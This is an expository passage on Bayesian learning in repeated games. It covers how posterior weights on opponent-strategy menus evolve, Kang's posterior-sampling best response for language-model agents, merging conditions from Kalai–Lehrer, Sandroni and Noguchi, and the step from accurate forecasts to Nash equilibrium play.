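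*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes how AI researchers use such lists to control an agent among others whose behavior is unknown. Each entry, or "type", is a black-box program that takes the history and returns action probabilities. Designers write the types by hand, generate them from the rules of the game, or extract them from records of past play. Albrecht and colleagues also extend Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to games with a changing environment, such as a maze in which the players move, by treating the environment as one more player whose actions are the changes of state.

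### How wrong entries lose weight

Let g be a wrong entry and f₂ the true one. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after history h are

w_g(h) / w_f(h) = (w_g / w_f) × L_g(h) / L_f(h),

where L is again the probability that a player using that strategy would have made player 2's choices.

If g is deterministic, L_g(h) drops to zero at g's first wrong prediction and stays there. Kang calls this "hard refutation" and designs menus that rely on it. The menu for the prisoner's dilemma has eight deterministic entries: the grim trigger, "always defect", and six cycles that ignore the other player (CD, DC, CCD, CDD, CCCD and CDDD, each repeated forever). Suppose player 1 gives each entry a weight of 1/8, player 2 uses the grim trigger, and both players cooperate.

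| Cooperative rounds so far | Entries left | Weight on the grim trigger | Forecast of cooperation in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After four rounds she is certain, and all her later forecasts are exactly right. Refutations must eventually stop when the list is finite and its entries are deterministic, whereas in the earlier trigger example the list was infinite and she never became certain.

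An entry with random choices loses weight gradually. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability 0.7 in every round, and player 1 thinks this strategy and a fair coin are equally likely. Each time he cooperates, the log odds in favor of the truth rise by ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336. Each time he defects, they fall by ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.511. The average change is

0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 nats a round,

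which is the relative entropy between the two coins. After 100 rounds the expected log odds are about 8.2, or odds of roughly 3,700 to 1. The actual figure varies a good deal, with a standard deviation of 3.9. There is still a 2% chance that the fair coin has more weight than the truth, which happens if he has cooperated 60 times or fewer.

When strategies depend on the history, the evidence against an entry also depends on which histories occur. Kang studies strategies that look back only a fixed number of rounds, so that a player is always in one of finitely many memory states. The average evidence against an entry is then the sum, over states, of the relative entropy in each state times the share of rounds spent there. Even if no observation rules an entry out, it loses all its weight if it disagrees with the true strategy in a state that recurs in a positive share of rounds.

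For example, suppose player 2 plays a forgiving tit-for-tat that leaves a defection unpunished with probability 0.3, and a wrong model on the menu is identical except that this probability is 0.1. The two models' predictions differ only in rounds after player 1 defects, when the relative entropy is 0.154 nats. If she defects in 5% of rounds, the evidence averages 0.0077 nats a round, and she needs about 1,070 rounds to reach the log odds that took 100 rounds in the coin example. If she never defects, she gets no evidence to distinguish the two models.

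### When the evidence runs out

Two models on the menu can both keep positive weight forever if they imply the same probabilities after every history that occurs, or if they differ only in a situation that arises a few times. Albrecht and colleagues give an example of the second case with two types of player 2. Both cooperate if player 1 has just cooperated. If she has just defected, they switch to permanent defection, with probability 0.1 in one type and 0.5 in the other. Suppose the two types start out equally likely, and player 2 switches after her first defection. The weight on the second type rises to 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, and stays there, because both types defect forever after the switch. Player 1 can then predict his play exactly, even though she never learns which type he is.

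This is typical of finite menus that contain the truth. Consider the ratio L_g(h)/L_f(h) for a wrong entry g. Under the true distribution, its expected value after the next round is never more than its current value, and a nonnegative quantity with this property converges with probability one. If the limit is zero, g loses all its weight. If the limit is positive, the factor by which the ratio changes each round must approach one, as it did for φₙ in the proof of the merging theorem. That factor is the probability of player 2's action under g divided by its true probability, so g comes to make correct forecasts along the path.

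### Predicting without identifying

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 is equally likely to always cooperate, to use the grim trigger or to play tit-for-tat. As long as she cooperates, all three strategies imply that he cooperates in the next round. Her forecast is therefore exactly right in every round, but the posterior weights stay at one third each, so she never learns which strategy he uses.

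She could find out quickly. If she defected once and then went back to cooperating, his next action would show whether he always cooperates, and the one after that would separate tit-for-tat from the grim trigger. But the test is expensive. With the payoffs used so far and a discount factor δ above 0.4, she can earn at most 5 a round against a player who always cooperates and at most 3 against tit-for-tat. Against the grim trigger, a plan that starts with a defection is worth at most 5(1 − δ). Any such plan is therefore worth at most

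[5 + 3 + 5(1 − δ)] / 3

on average, which is less than 3 if δ is above 0.8. Cooperating forever is worth 3 for certain. A patient player who maximizes expected payoff therefore never runs the test. This calculation already gives her full credit for anything the test would teach her, as does the planning algorithm that Albrecht and colleagues study, so her ignorance does not come from a failure to value information.

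*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for games with hidden information. A player who best-responds to her current model of the opponent may not collect the observations needed to identify him. Even reaching every situation in which he must decide is not enough to identify him.

This ignorance does little harm to a player who responds to her whole belief. In the example, cooperation is the best plan given her weights, because the risk that her opponent plays the grim trigger outweighs what she could gain from a test. The same ignorance can do more harm to a player who acts on one hypothesis at a time.

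### Sampling one hypothesis and responding to it

Kang studies such a player as a model of language-model agents. These agents choose by random sampling from a distribution over outputs, and Kang cites experiments in which their choices depart systematically from expected-utility maximization. Under the rule that Kang calls *posterior-sampling best response*, a player does two things after each history:

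1. She draws one opponent strategy at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights.
2. She chooses a plan for the rest of the game that is a best response to that strategy.

With the same three-entry menu and δ = 0.9, player 1 cooperates if she draws the grim trigger or tit-for-tat and defects if she draws "always cooperate". The weights do not change as long as both players have cooperated, so until her first defection she defects with probability 1/3 in each round, and she has a 98% chance of defecting at least once in ten rounds. Unlike the player who maximizes expected payoff, she finds out which strategy she is facing, but if it is the grim trigger, she has permanently ended cooperation by the time she knows.

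Kang's first result limits how much a player can lose by sampling, as judged by her own beliefs. Scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let pₖ be the posterior weight of entry k. The loss, compared with the best response to the whole belief, is at most

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ².

D is the probability that two independent draws from the posterior differ. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. To prove the bound, let Mₖ be the most she could earn against entry k. She draws entry k with probability pₖ and also assigns probability pₖ to it being the true one, so her rule is worth at least Σ pₖ²Mₖ. No plan can be worth more than Σ pₖMₖ. Since each Mₖ is at most 1, the difference is at most Σ(pₖ − pₖ²), which equals D.

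The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose player 1 earns 1 for matching an opponent who always plays A (probability 0.9) or always plays B (probability 0.1). Her best plan is to play A, which earns 0.9 on average. If she samples, she matches with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so she loses 0.08, while the bound is 0.18.

The bound also counts every disagreement between entries, whether or not it matters to player 1. For example, the strategies gₜ follow the grim trigger for t rounds and then defect forever. If player 1 defects in round 3, the grim trigger, g₇, g₈ and all later ones defect in every later round. No further evidence can separate them, and she has no reason to care which one she faces. Kang therefore calls two entries *payoff-equivalent* after a history if every plan player 1 could follow from there on earns the same against both.

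### What the identifiability assumption requires

With this definition, Kang's Assumption 3 for a player with a finite menu has two parts:

- The opponent's true strategy is on the menu, with positive prior weight.
- With probability one, the posterior weight of the entries that are payoff-equivalent to the truth converges to 1.

Under this assumption, the plan that a sampling player selects is eventually within any given ε of a best response to her belief (Proposition 4.2). The proof is much like that of the first bound. Let β be the weight on entries that are not equivalent to the truth, and M the most she could earn against the truth. She draws an entry equivalent to the truth with probability 1 − β, and her belief gives such entries the same total probability, so her expected payoff from sampling is at least (1 − β)²M. Her expected payoff from the best plan is at most (1 − β)M + β. The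 difference is at most 2β, which goes to zero.

If nine equivalent entries and one other each have a weight of 0.1, the first bound is 0.9 and the new one is 0.2. The guarantee applies to the plan the player selects after each history, but she may abandon that plan one round later when she draws again. To turn the guarantee into a result about play, Kang must also assume that the player carries out the plan she selects.

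The second part of the assumption requires much more than accurate forecasts. Payoff equivalence covers *every* plan, including plans that start with a defection, so it depends on how player 2 would respond to things player 1 may never do. Accurate prediction of the path doesn't establish those responses: "always cooperate", grim trigger and tit-for-tat all give perfect forecasts on the cooperative path, but no two of them are equivalent. Kang acknowledges that the two requirements are logically distinct. Having the true model on the menu is enough for accurate prediction, but the second part needs a separate justification.

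The assumption can also be stricter than a sampling player needs. If the menu contains only the grim trigger and tit-for-tat, a patient player cooperates whichever one she draws, so she loses nothing by sampling. The assumption still fails, because the two models are not equivalent and the posterior never separates them on a cooperative path. They differ in that a single defection lowers her payoff more against the grim trigger.

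Kang's Appendix C.1 gives two conditions that are easier to check. The stronger, hard refutation, requires that all entries are deterministic, that the truth is among them, and that with probability one every wrong entry makes a wrong prediction at some point on the path. The weaker only requires that L_g/L_f go to zero for every wrong entry g. The condition on memory states guarantees this. Under either condition, the posterior weight of the true strategy itself converges to 1. With hard refutation and a finite menu, β reaches zero after finitely many rounds.

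These conditions hold for the eight-entry menu above because Kang left out "always cooperate" and any trigger strategy with the same cooperative path and punishment as one already on the menu. No observation on a cooperative path could have refuted the omitted strategies. Leaving them out makes the menu easy to learn from, but it assumes away the hypotheses that are hardest to tell apart. Kang makes the claim only for these sparse menus and says that the menu agents plan with in practice may be broader.

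The same approach works when player 1 does not know her own payoffs and sees only noisy realizations of them. She then also draws a payoff table from a second finite menu. Kang shows that player 1's loss is at most 2β + 4γ, where β is the weight on opponent strategies that are wrong in a way that matters and γ is the corresponding weight for payoff tables. With normally distributed noise, a table that is off by half a standard deviation for some pair of actions loses 0.125 nats on average each time that pair occurs. Errors about pairs that never occur go uncorrected, as do errors about untested responses.

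### When the truth is not on the menu

Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability 0.7, but the menu contains only a coin with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.9. If player 1 initially gives them equal weight, her first forecast is 0.7, which is correct. Both coins are off by 0.2, but the relative entropy from the truth is 0.082 for the first coin and 0.154 for the second. The difference of 0.071 nats a round gives expected log odds of 7.1 after 100 rounds, or about 1,260 to 1 in favor of the first coin. As player 1 becomes more certain that player 2 is using the first coin, which is false, her forecast converges to 0.5.

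In 1966, Robert Berk proved the general result for independent observations, that posterior weight collects on the candidates with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. These candidates fit best by that measure, but they may still forecast poorly.

If all entries on the menu are deterministic, the posterior can become undefined. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, the menu consists of "always A" and "always B", while the opponent chooses A or B with equal probability each round. Once both actions have occurred, each entry has made a wrong prediction, so both likelihoods are zero and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

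Albrecht and colleagues try adding up the probabilities an entry gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This method handles this opponent correctly but can fail against a simple one. If the opponent always plays A and the menu contains "always A" and a fair coin, the sums after t rounds are t and t/2. So the weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and the forecast of A stays at 5/6, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would have converged to certainty.

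Another fix is to let every rule err occasionally. One version of Kang's software does this by keeping all probabilities between one in a million and one minus that. Suppose the menu contains only "always A" and "always B", and the opponent actually tosses a fair coin each round. Each observation then multiplies the odds by about a million in favor of the rule that predicted it, so player 1 is almost certain of "always A" when A has occurred just once more often than B. The lead switches between A and B infinitely often, and she swings between near certainties forever. Her beliefs never settle on either rule because both are equally far from the truth.

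In a game, player 1's own actions affect which entry fits best, and this can produce cycles even without such a tie. Suppose the probability that player 2 cooperates depends on what she did in the previous round, and her menu has a "responsive" and an "unresponsive" entry:

| | After she cooperated | After she defected |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Responsive entry | 0.9 | 0.1 |
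| Unresponsive entry | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose δ is 0.9 and she always plays a best response to the entry with more weight. When that is the responsive entry, she cooperates. But when she cooperates, the unresponsive entry fits better, and the log odds move towards it by 0.29 nats a round on average. Once the unresponsive entry has more weight, she defects. The responsive entry then fits better, and the log odds move back by 0.15 nats a round. She never settles on either entry. In the long run she cooperates in about a third of rounds, because the two drifts cancel at that share.

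Yaw Nyarko published the first example of this kind in 1991, in which a monopolist learns about demand but has ruled out the true demand curve. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed a general theory in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player chooses optimally given her beliefs, and her beliefs put weight only on the models that fit best given how everyone behaves. Beliefs and behavior therefore depend on each other. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) makes this dependence explicit for decision problems with a changing state, where the best-fitting models minimize an average relative entropy weighted by the equilibrium frequencies of states and actions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that posterior weight concentrates on the best-fitting models if behavior settles down, but they do not prove that behavior settles down.

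In the example it doesn't, because player 1 cooperates under one belief and defects under another. Esponda, Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto later analyzed the long-run frequencies of actions directly in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019). Their more general notion of equilibrium allows different beliefs to justify different actions.

Wrong beliefs can persist even if a player has not ruled out the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) shows this for a single decision maker whose initial belief is concentrated near an incorrect Berk–Nash equilibrium. But if a finite menu includes the truth, the merging theorem applies, so in the long run player 1 can be wrong only about what would happen off the path of play.

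### Whether a sampling opponent can be on the menu

An opponent who samples from his own posterior may act on a different rule every round, much like the opponent for whom the "always A, always B" menu failed. His full strategy is still fixed, but it is unlikely to be one of the simple rules that people put on menus.

Suppose both players use Kang's eight-entry menu with equal prior weights, sample an entry afresh every round, and have a discount factor above 0.4. The best response to the grim trigger is to cooperate, but the best response to any of the other seven entries is to defect, because none of them reacts to what the other player does. So each player cooperates in round 1 with probability 1/8, which no entry on the menu does.

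In 63 cases out of 64, at least one player defects in round 1, and both defect in every round after that. Of the models on the menu, "always defect" fits a player who defected in round 1, and the grim trigger fits one who cooperated in round 1 but whose opponent defected. Within a few rounds both players' forecasts are exactly right, although neither had the other's true strategy on the menu.

In the remaining case, both cooperate in round 1. Cooperation lasts only if both also draw the grim trigger in rounds 2, 3 and 4, which has probability 1/36 × 1/9 × 1/4, or 1 in 1,296. Otherwise at least one player sees the other cooperate for a while, then defect without provocation and keep defecting forever. No entry fits that sequence, so by the end of round 5 this player has ruled out all eight and cannot form a posterior. This happens with a probability of about 1.6%, so absolute continuity fails.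 Allowing for occasional slips would help, because "always defect" mispredicts only a few rounds on such a path, while the cycles keep mispredicting.

Kang's proof that the eight-entry menu satisfies Assumption 3 assumes that the true opponent is the grim trigger, so it does not cover a game between two sampling players. Whether such players behave like the grim trigger depends on their initial beliefs. If both start with equal weights, the probability that they settle into permanent cooperation is 1 in 82,944. If both start with a weight of 0.99 on the grim trigger and divide the rest equally among the other entries, the probability is about 96%.

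A sampling player's behavior depends on the menu. If both players use the same menu, adding the sampling player's own strategy to it therefore changes the behavior that the new entry is supposed to describe.

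## Weaker conditions that still give accurate near-term forecasts

A player can forecast the next round well even if she assigns probability zero to her opponent's true strategy. Suppose player 1 has the uniform prior from earlier over player 2's fixed probability θ of playing L, and player 2 plays L with probability 0.7 in every round and R otherwise. After 70 L's in 100 rounds, player 1's forecast of L is 71/102, or 0.696, and it converges to 0.7. Absolute continuity fails because she gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.7.

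In the proof of the merging theorem, the ratio φₙ = P(hₙ)/Q(hₙ) converged to a finite positive number. Here it grows roughly in proportion to √n, from 8.8 after 70 L's in 100 rounds to about 87 after 7,000 L's in 10,000 rounds. Her next-round forecasts still become accurate, because their accuracy depends only on φₙ₊₁/φₙ, which goes to 1. Her expected total forecast error also grows without bound, from about 1.7 nats over the first 100 rounds to 4.0 over the first 10,000, but the average per round falls from 0.017 nats to 0.0004.

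### How far ahead the forecasts are accurate

Weak merging requires that for every fixed number of rounds k, and for P-almost every path,

largest value of |P(A | hₙ) − Q(A | hₙ)| over events A about the next k rounds

goes to zero as n grows. It is enough to check k = 1, as Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, notes with credit to Lehrer and Smorodinsky.

To see why, let eₙ be the largest gap for events about round n + 1 alone. Start from player 1's forecast of the next k rounds and replace her probabilities with the true ones, one round at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most the expected error in that round, so the gap over k rounds is at most

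E_P[eₙ + eₙ₊₁ + … + eₙ₊ₖ₋₁ | hₙ].

If eₙ goes to zero along almost every path, so does each of these k expected values, because the errors never exceed 1. With an infinite horizon, the sum has infinitely many terms, so it can stay large even as each term goes to zero.

After 70 L's in 100 rounds, for example, player 1 gives probability 0.032 to ten L's in a row, and the true probability is 0.028. But she gives a probability of only 0.17 to the share of L's over the next 100,000 rounds being between 0.69 and 0.71, which is practically certain. More data would correct this forecast, but she would always be just as wrong over some longer horizon.

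Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gives an example with two players. Both earn 2 if they play top and left, both earn 1 if they play bottom and right, and otherwise both earn nothing. Each believes that the other chooses with fixed probabilities. With the uniform prior, each starts with a forecast of 1/2 for the other's better action. Anything above 1/3 makes it optimal to respond in kind, so they play top and left in every round. After n rounds, player 1 gives probability

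(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

to left in all of the next k rounds. At n = 100 this is 0.990 for one round, 0.910 for ten, 0.502 for a hundred and 0.010 for ten thousand. For "left forever" it is zero after every history, although that is what happens. These players follow a Nash equilibrium path from the first round, and still their beliefs violate absolute continuity as badly as beliefs can.

The distance d, which gives the gap over k rounds a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, comes from Sandroni. In this example the gap over k rounds is k/(n + k + 1), so after n rounds

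d = Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ × k/(n + k + 1).

At n = 100 this is about 0.019, while the largest gap over all events, dₙ, is 1.

In general, d goes to zero exactly when weak merging holds. If weak merging holds, d eventually falls below any ε > 0, because the terms beyond some K add up to less than ε/2, and the first K gaps eventually become small enough that their terms do too. Conversely, the gap over k rounds is at most 2ᵏd, so it goes to zero if d does. The weights 2⁻ᵏ are a convention, though, and don't reflect how much the players care about the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, 37% of the weight in a player's payoff lies more than a hundred rounds ahead, where disagreements barely affect d. Such a player may have to wait until d is very small before her forecasts are good enough for planning.

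### Belief near the truth is not enough

The uniform prior works for the coin even though it gives no weight to θ = 0.7. It does give positive weight to every interval around 0.7, but Kalai and Lehrer showed with an example that this cannot be the whole explanation. A belief can put positive weight on every neighborhood of the true strategy (the strategies whose probabilities are within ε of the true ones after every history) and still produce bad forecasts. Their example contrasts strategies that are nearly constant with strategies that switch at some time n. The weights below keep the arithmetic simple.

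Suppose player 2 always plays L. Player 1 puts half of her prior weight on fixed probabilities θ, spread evenly as before, so every neighborhood of "always L" has positive weight. She puts the other half on "switchers", who play L for some number of rounds and then R forever. She thinks a switcher plays L for at least n rounds with probability 1/√(n + 1).

Under the fixed-θ half of her belief, n rounds of L have probability 1/(n + 1), which shrinks faster than the 1/√(n + 1) under the switcher half, so her belief shifts toward the switchers. After 9,999 rounds of L, she is 99% sure that player 2 is a switcher and will eventually play R forever. But she gives R a probability of only 0.00005 in the next round, because the switch could come in any of a great many rounds. Her near-term forecasts therefore converge to the truth even as her long-run forecast becomes almost completely wrong. The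 learner with only the uniform prior was never this far off, because she came to expect a long-run frequency of L close to 1.

Now change only the switching times. Let switchers switch after exactly 10, 100, 1,000, … rounds, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Rounds of L so far | Forecast of L in the next round |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.535 |
| 99 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 0.510 |
| 999 | 1.0000 |
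| 1,000 | 0.502 |

At each possible switching time, half of the remaining switchers would switch. By then the fixed-θ strategies have too little weight to matter, so the forecast returns to about one half infinitely often. Weak merging fails even though player 1 gave positive weight to every neighborhood of the truth from the start.

### Allowing rare failures

In this example the forecasts are bad in rounds 11, 101, 1,001 and so on, which is five of the first million rounds. *Almost weak merging* allows such failures. It requires that for every margin ε, every horizon k and P-almost every path, player 1's forecasts of the next k rounds be within ε of the truth on a set of rounds with density one, meaning that the share of rounds outside the set goes to zero. Nachbar's impossibility theorem for optimizing players uses this weaker standard.

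Lehrer and Smorodinsky showed in *Compatible Measures and Merging* that positive weight around the truth is enough for almost weak merging. A convenient form of the condition is that for every ε > 0, the belief gives some positive weight w(ε) to strategies that never assign an action less than 1 − ε times its true probability. The entropy argument for a grain of truth needs only a small change. For every history of n rounds,

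Q(hₙ) ≥ w(ε) × (1 − ε)ⁿ × P(hₙ).

So the expected total forecast error over n rounds is at most

ln(1/w(ε)) + n × ln(1/(1 − ε)).

Dividing by n and letting n grow makes the first term vanish, which leaves a long-run average error of at most ln(1/(1 − ε)). Since this holds for every ε, the average error goes to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected share of rounds with an error above any fixed size then goes to zero too. A slightly longer argument shows that the actual share also goes to zero along almost every path.

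A grain of truth is the case in which the weight stays positive at ε = 0, and the bound on total error is then fixed. With weight only near the truth, the bound keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. The player who expects a switch after 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds has a total error of ln 64, or 4.2 nats, after a million rounds. That error is concentrated in a few rounds where her forecast is nearly useless, so a small average error is of little help if she has the most at stake in those rounds.

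### When a nearby belief satisfies absolute continuity

Sandroni looked for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for accurate near-term forecasts. In the coordination example, suppose we keep player 1's belief through round 100 and replace it with the truth, "always left", from round 101 onwards. The modified belief gives the actual path a probability of 1/101 instead of zero, so absolute continuity now holds. Yet the two beliefs give almost the same near-term forecasts, because the distance d between them never exceeds 0.02 along the actual path.

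Sandroni calls a modified belief an *ε-perturbation* if there is a set of paths with true probability at least 1 − ε on which, after every round,

- the modified and original predictive distributions are within distance ε of each other, as measured by d; and
- the player's actual strategy is within ε of a best response to the modified belief.

The players' strategies are *almost absolutely continuous* with respect to their beliefs if, for every ε > 0, each player's belief has an ε-perturbation that satisfies absolute continuity.

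This condition is sufficient because the modified forecasts approach the truth, by the merging theorem, and the original forecasts stay close to the modified ones. For the converse, Sandroni assumes that whenever a player randomizes, each action the player might take has probability above some fixed positive number. If forecasts eventually become accurate, we can then modify the belief as in the example, keeping the original until a late enough round and switching to the truth afterwards.

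This condition is hard to use as a test because finding the modified belief requires already knowing that the original forecasts become accurate, and roughly when. It is more useful for what it implies about absolute continuity. Any behavior that goes with accurate near-term forecasts is also nearly optimal for some belief that satisfies absolute continuity and makes almost the same forecasts. Absolute continuity therefore restricts beliefs far more than behavior, and someone watching the players could never reject it on the evidence of such play.

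### Which strategies a single prior can learn

Noguchi asks how large a set of strategies one prior can learn to predict, rather than whether a belief fits one true strategy. No prior can learn to predict every strategy, because whatever player 1 believes, player 2's strategy could be to play, after every history, the action that player 1 considers less likely. Player 1's forecast would then be off by at least 1/2 in every round.

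Noguchi's answer uses *conditioning rules*, which sort all finite histories into finitely many classes. For example, one rule groups histories by their last two rounds. A list of rules *eventually generates* a strategy if, for every ε > 0, the list contains a rule such that, with probability one, from some round on, the strategy's action probabilities differ by at most ε between histories in the same class. Noguchi proves that some prior weakly merges with every strategy in a set if and only if a single countable list of rules eventually generates them all. In a repeated game, where the paths that occur also depend on player 1's own strategy, the same holds for each strategy she might use.

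One half of the theorem has a short proof. For any prior, sorting histories by the forecasts it implies, into bins of width 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, gives a countable list of rules. If the forecasts approach the true probabilities, then histories in the same narrow bin must eventually have nearly the same true probabilities, so the list eventually generates the true strategy.

For the other half, Noguchi constructs a prior from conditional frequencies. Player 1 starts with a coarse rule for sorting histories into classes and forecasts, in each class, the frequencies she has seen there. Once a class has enough observations, she splits it using the next finer rule. If each player has two actions and successive rules use the last one, two, three and then four rounds, Noguchi's formula requires 12 observations in a class before she moves from one round to two, 40 before she moves to three and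 94 before she moves to four. These numbers grow fast enough that the probability of a misleading frequency, summed over all later classes and sample sizes, is finite and shrinks to zero. With probability one, she is therefore misled only finitely often, while her classes become fine enough to capture every regularity on the list.

Such a prior can learn large sets of strategies. A rule with a single class covers all strategies with fixed probabilities, including every value of θ. Rules that sort histories by a fixed number of recent rounds cover every strategy with finite memory, whatever its probabilities. A countable list of rules covers all strategies that a finite automaton can carry out, such as the grim trigger. Noguchi uses a larger list, which contains every rule for which an algorithm can decide whether two histories belong to the same class. This list also covers some players who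 learn, such as one who cooperates with probability (c + 1)/(t + 2) after seeing c cooperations in t rounds.

A prior that lets a player learn every strategy on this last list exists, but no algorithm could compute her forecasts. If one could, another algorithm could use it to play, in every round, an action she considers unlikely. That strategy would itself be on the list, and she would fail to learn it.

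Player 1's own actions may also affect what she can learn. In an example from Noguchi, player 2 tosses a fair coin after any history in which player 1 chose R in each of the first n rounds, and may do anything after other histories. Player 1 can easily learn to predict him if she starts with n rounds of R, but if she plays L in one of those rounds, no prior covers everything he might do.

Strong merging is possible only for much smaller sets of distributions. Noguchi cites a 2010 theorem by Daniil Ryabko, which implies, under a mild condition, that if one prior strongly merges with every distribution in a set, then the set has a countable subset whose members come arbitrarily close to all the others, even when the comparison includes events in the infinite future. Coins with different values of θ are as far apart as possible by this standard, since each is certain to have a different long-run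 frequency. There are uncountably many such coins, so no prior can strongly merge with them all.

### The objection that the conditions assume the answer

Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico doubt that any of this explains why players come to agree. They prove the merging theorem with a series of bets. Suppose one observer always thinks L has probability 0.7 and another always thinks 0.5. The second agrees to pay the first 4 whenever L occurs and to receive 6 whenever R occurs. The first expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on each bet, and the second expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If they repeat the bet forever, each is certain to come out ahead on average, so each gives probability zero to an event that the other is certain will happen. The same construction works for any disagreement that keeps recurring above some fixed size. Absolute continuity rules out such bets from the start,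 and Miller and Sanchirico conclude that assuming it without an independent reason to believe it amounts to assuming convergence.

*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1997) goes further, showing that a randomly drawn prior fails even to weakly merge with a fixed true distribution, with probability one. A prior can be written as a table with one next-round forecast for each history. Suppose each forecast in the table is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each is then within 0.1 of the truth with probability at most 0.2, so ten in a row are this close with probability at most about one in ten million, and the probability that all forecasts from some round on are this close is zero. The result also holds for a wide range of other ways to draw the table. It is enough that, along each path, either the forecasts do not concentrate near a single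 value in the long run, or distant forecasts become independent of one another while their variance stays away from zero.

The theorem shows that Bayes' rule alone does not produce agreement, but its relevance to people is less clear. In the random table, a forecast after 70 L's in 100 rounds is unrelated to those 70 L's. Suppose instead that everyone in a population believes in a fixed θ, with different but smooth priors that rule out no values. Along any path where the frequency of L settles at 0.7, all of their forecasts converge to 0.7. The variance of the forecasts vanishes, so this population violates both of the alternative assumptions. The theorem excludes populations whose members all learn from frequencies, and whether real players resemble them is an empirical question. Miller and Sanchirico would probably not object, since they call for restrictions on beliefs that draw on evidence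 about human behavior. They also concede in a note that absolute continuity can be reasonable when people are uncertain about a few parameters of an independent process.

Their complaint about coordination is harder to answer. They ask how players came to agree on a countable set of strategies, if they can satisfy the condition only by giving weight to the same set. Noguchi's theorem weakens the complaint because the players need not share a list of strategies. Each needs only a list of regularities that covers how the other actually plays, and such a list can cover uncountably many strategies. Norman adds that the list need only cover what an optimizing opponent will do, not everything an opponent could do. But an opponent's optimal play depends on his beliefs about the forecaster, and no theorem about a single forecaster can guarantee that her list will cover that play.

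## From accurate forecasts to Nash equilibrium play

A player can forecast her opponent perfectly and still respond badly. Kalai and Lehrer therefore assume that each player's strategy is a best response to her own belief, meaning that it maximizes her expected discounted payoff under that belief. Their argument first shows that the players' forecasts merge with the true probabilities of future play. Second, players who respond optimally to merged forecasts are in what Kalai and Lehrer call a subjective equilibrium. Third, for every subjective equilibrium, some exact or approximate Nash equilibrium produces nearly the same play.

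### Subjective equilibrium

In a *subjective equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to her belief, and her predictive distribution equals the true one. Her belief may still be wrong about what would follow an action she never takes. In a subjective η-equilibrium, the predictive and true distributions need only be η-close in Kalai and Lehrer's sense.

Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma believes that the other uses the grim trigger, but both cooperate in every round, whatever happens. With a discount factor of at least 0.4, each responds optimally to her belief, and all forecasts are right. This is a subjective equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could defect forever and earn 5 a round instead of 3.

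Optimizing players end up in a subjective η-equilibrium because a strategy that is optimal at the start of the game stays optimal in later rounds. If a player could improve on her strategy after some history she gave positive probability, she could raise her expected payoff from the start by planning to switch if that history occurred. So her strategy remains a best response to her updated belief along almost every path. By the merging theorem, her forecasts of the whole future also become η-close to the truth. Since there are finitely many players, this holds for all of them after some round.

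Lehrer and Sorin (1998) point out in *e-Consistent equilibrium in repeated games* that approximate optimality does not carry over in the same way. Suppose two players use the grim trigger in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts exactly 100 rounds, and care about their average payoff. The best deviation is to defect in the last round, which yields 5 instead of 3 and adds 0.02 to the average, so the two strategies form a 0.02-Nash equilibrium. But a player who has reached the last round can gain 2 in that round by defecting, so cooperating is no longer within 0.02 of optimal.

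Lehrer and Sorin call a profile *ε-consistent* if the players remain within ε of a best response after every history that has positive probability. In a discounted game, this condition constrains play in late rounds only if discounting restarts at the current round. With a discount factor of 0.9 applied from the first round, all payoffs after round 100 have a combined weight of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so any behavior after that round would count as nearly optimal. The results below restart discounting at the current round.

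### Repairing behavior off the path

The two unconditional cooperators are not in Nash equilibrium. Each player's only false belief is about how the other would respond to a defection. If both players used the grim trigger instead, these beliefs would be true, the players would be in Nash equilibrium, and the path of play would be the same.

The same repair works for any subjective equilibrium in which forecasts are exactly right. Give each player the following new strategy:

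- As long as the history is one that the actual strategies could have produced, do what you actually do.
- If some other player i is the first to take an action that her strategy rules out, do from then on what player i believed you would do.

Along the path, player i's forecasts were already correct, and after any deviation of hers the others now behave as she expected. Every plan she could follow therefore earns exactly what she thought it would earn. Since her actual strategy was a best response to her belief, it is now a best response to what the others really do. The same goes for every other player, so the new strategies are a Nash equilibrium with the original path. (If two players deviate in the same round, it doesn't matter what follows, because a Nash equilibrium only has to deter deviations by one player at a time.)

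Players need not have an incentive to carry out the punishments. Player 1 may expect player 2 to respond to a deviation in a way that would hurt player 2 as much as it hurts her, and the repaired strategies will include that response. The result is a Nash equilibrium but need not be a *subgame-perfect* one, in which players would also respond optimally after deviations.

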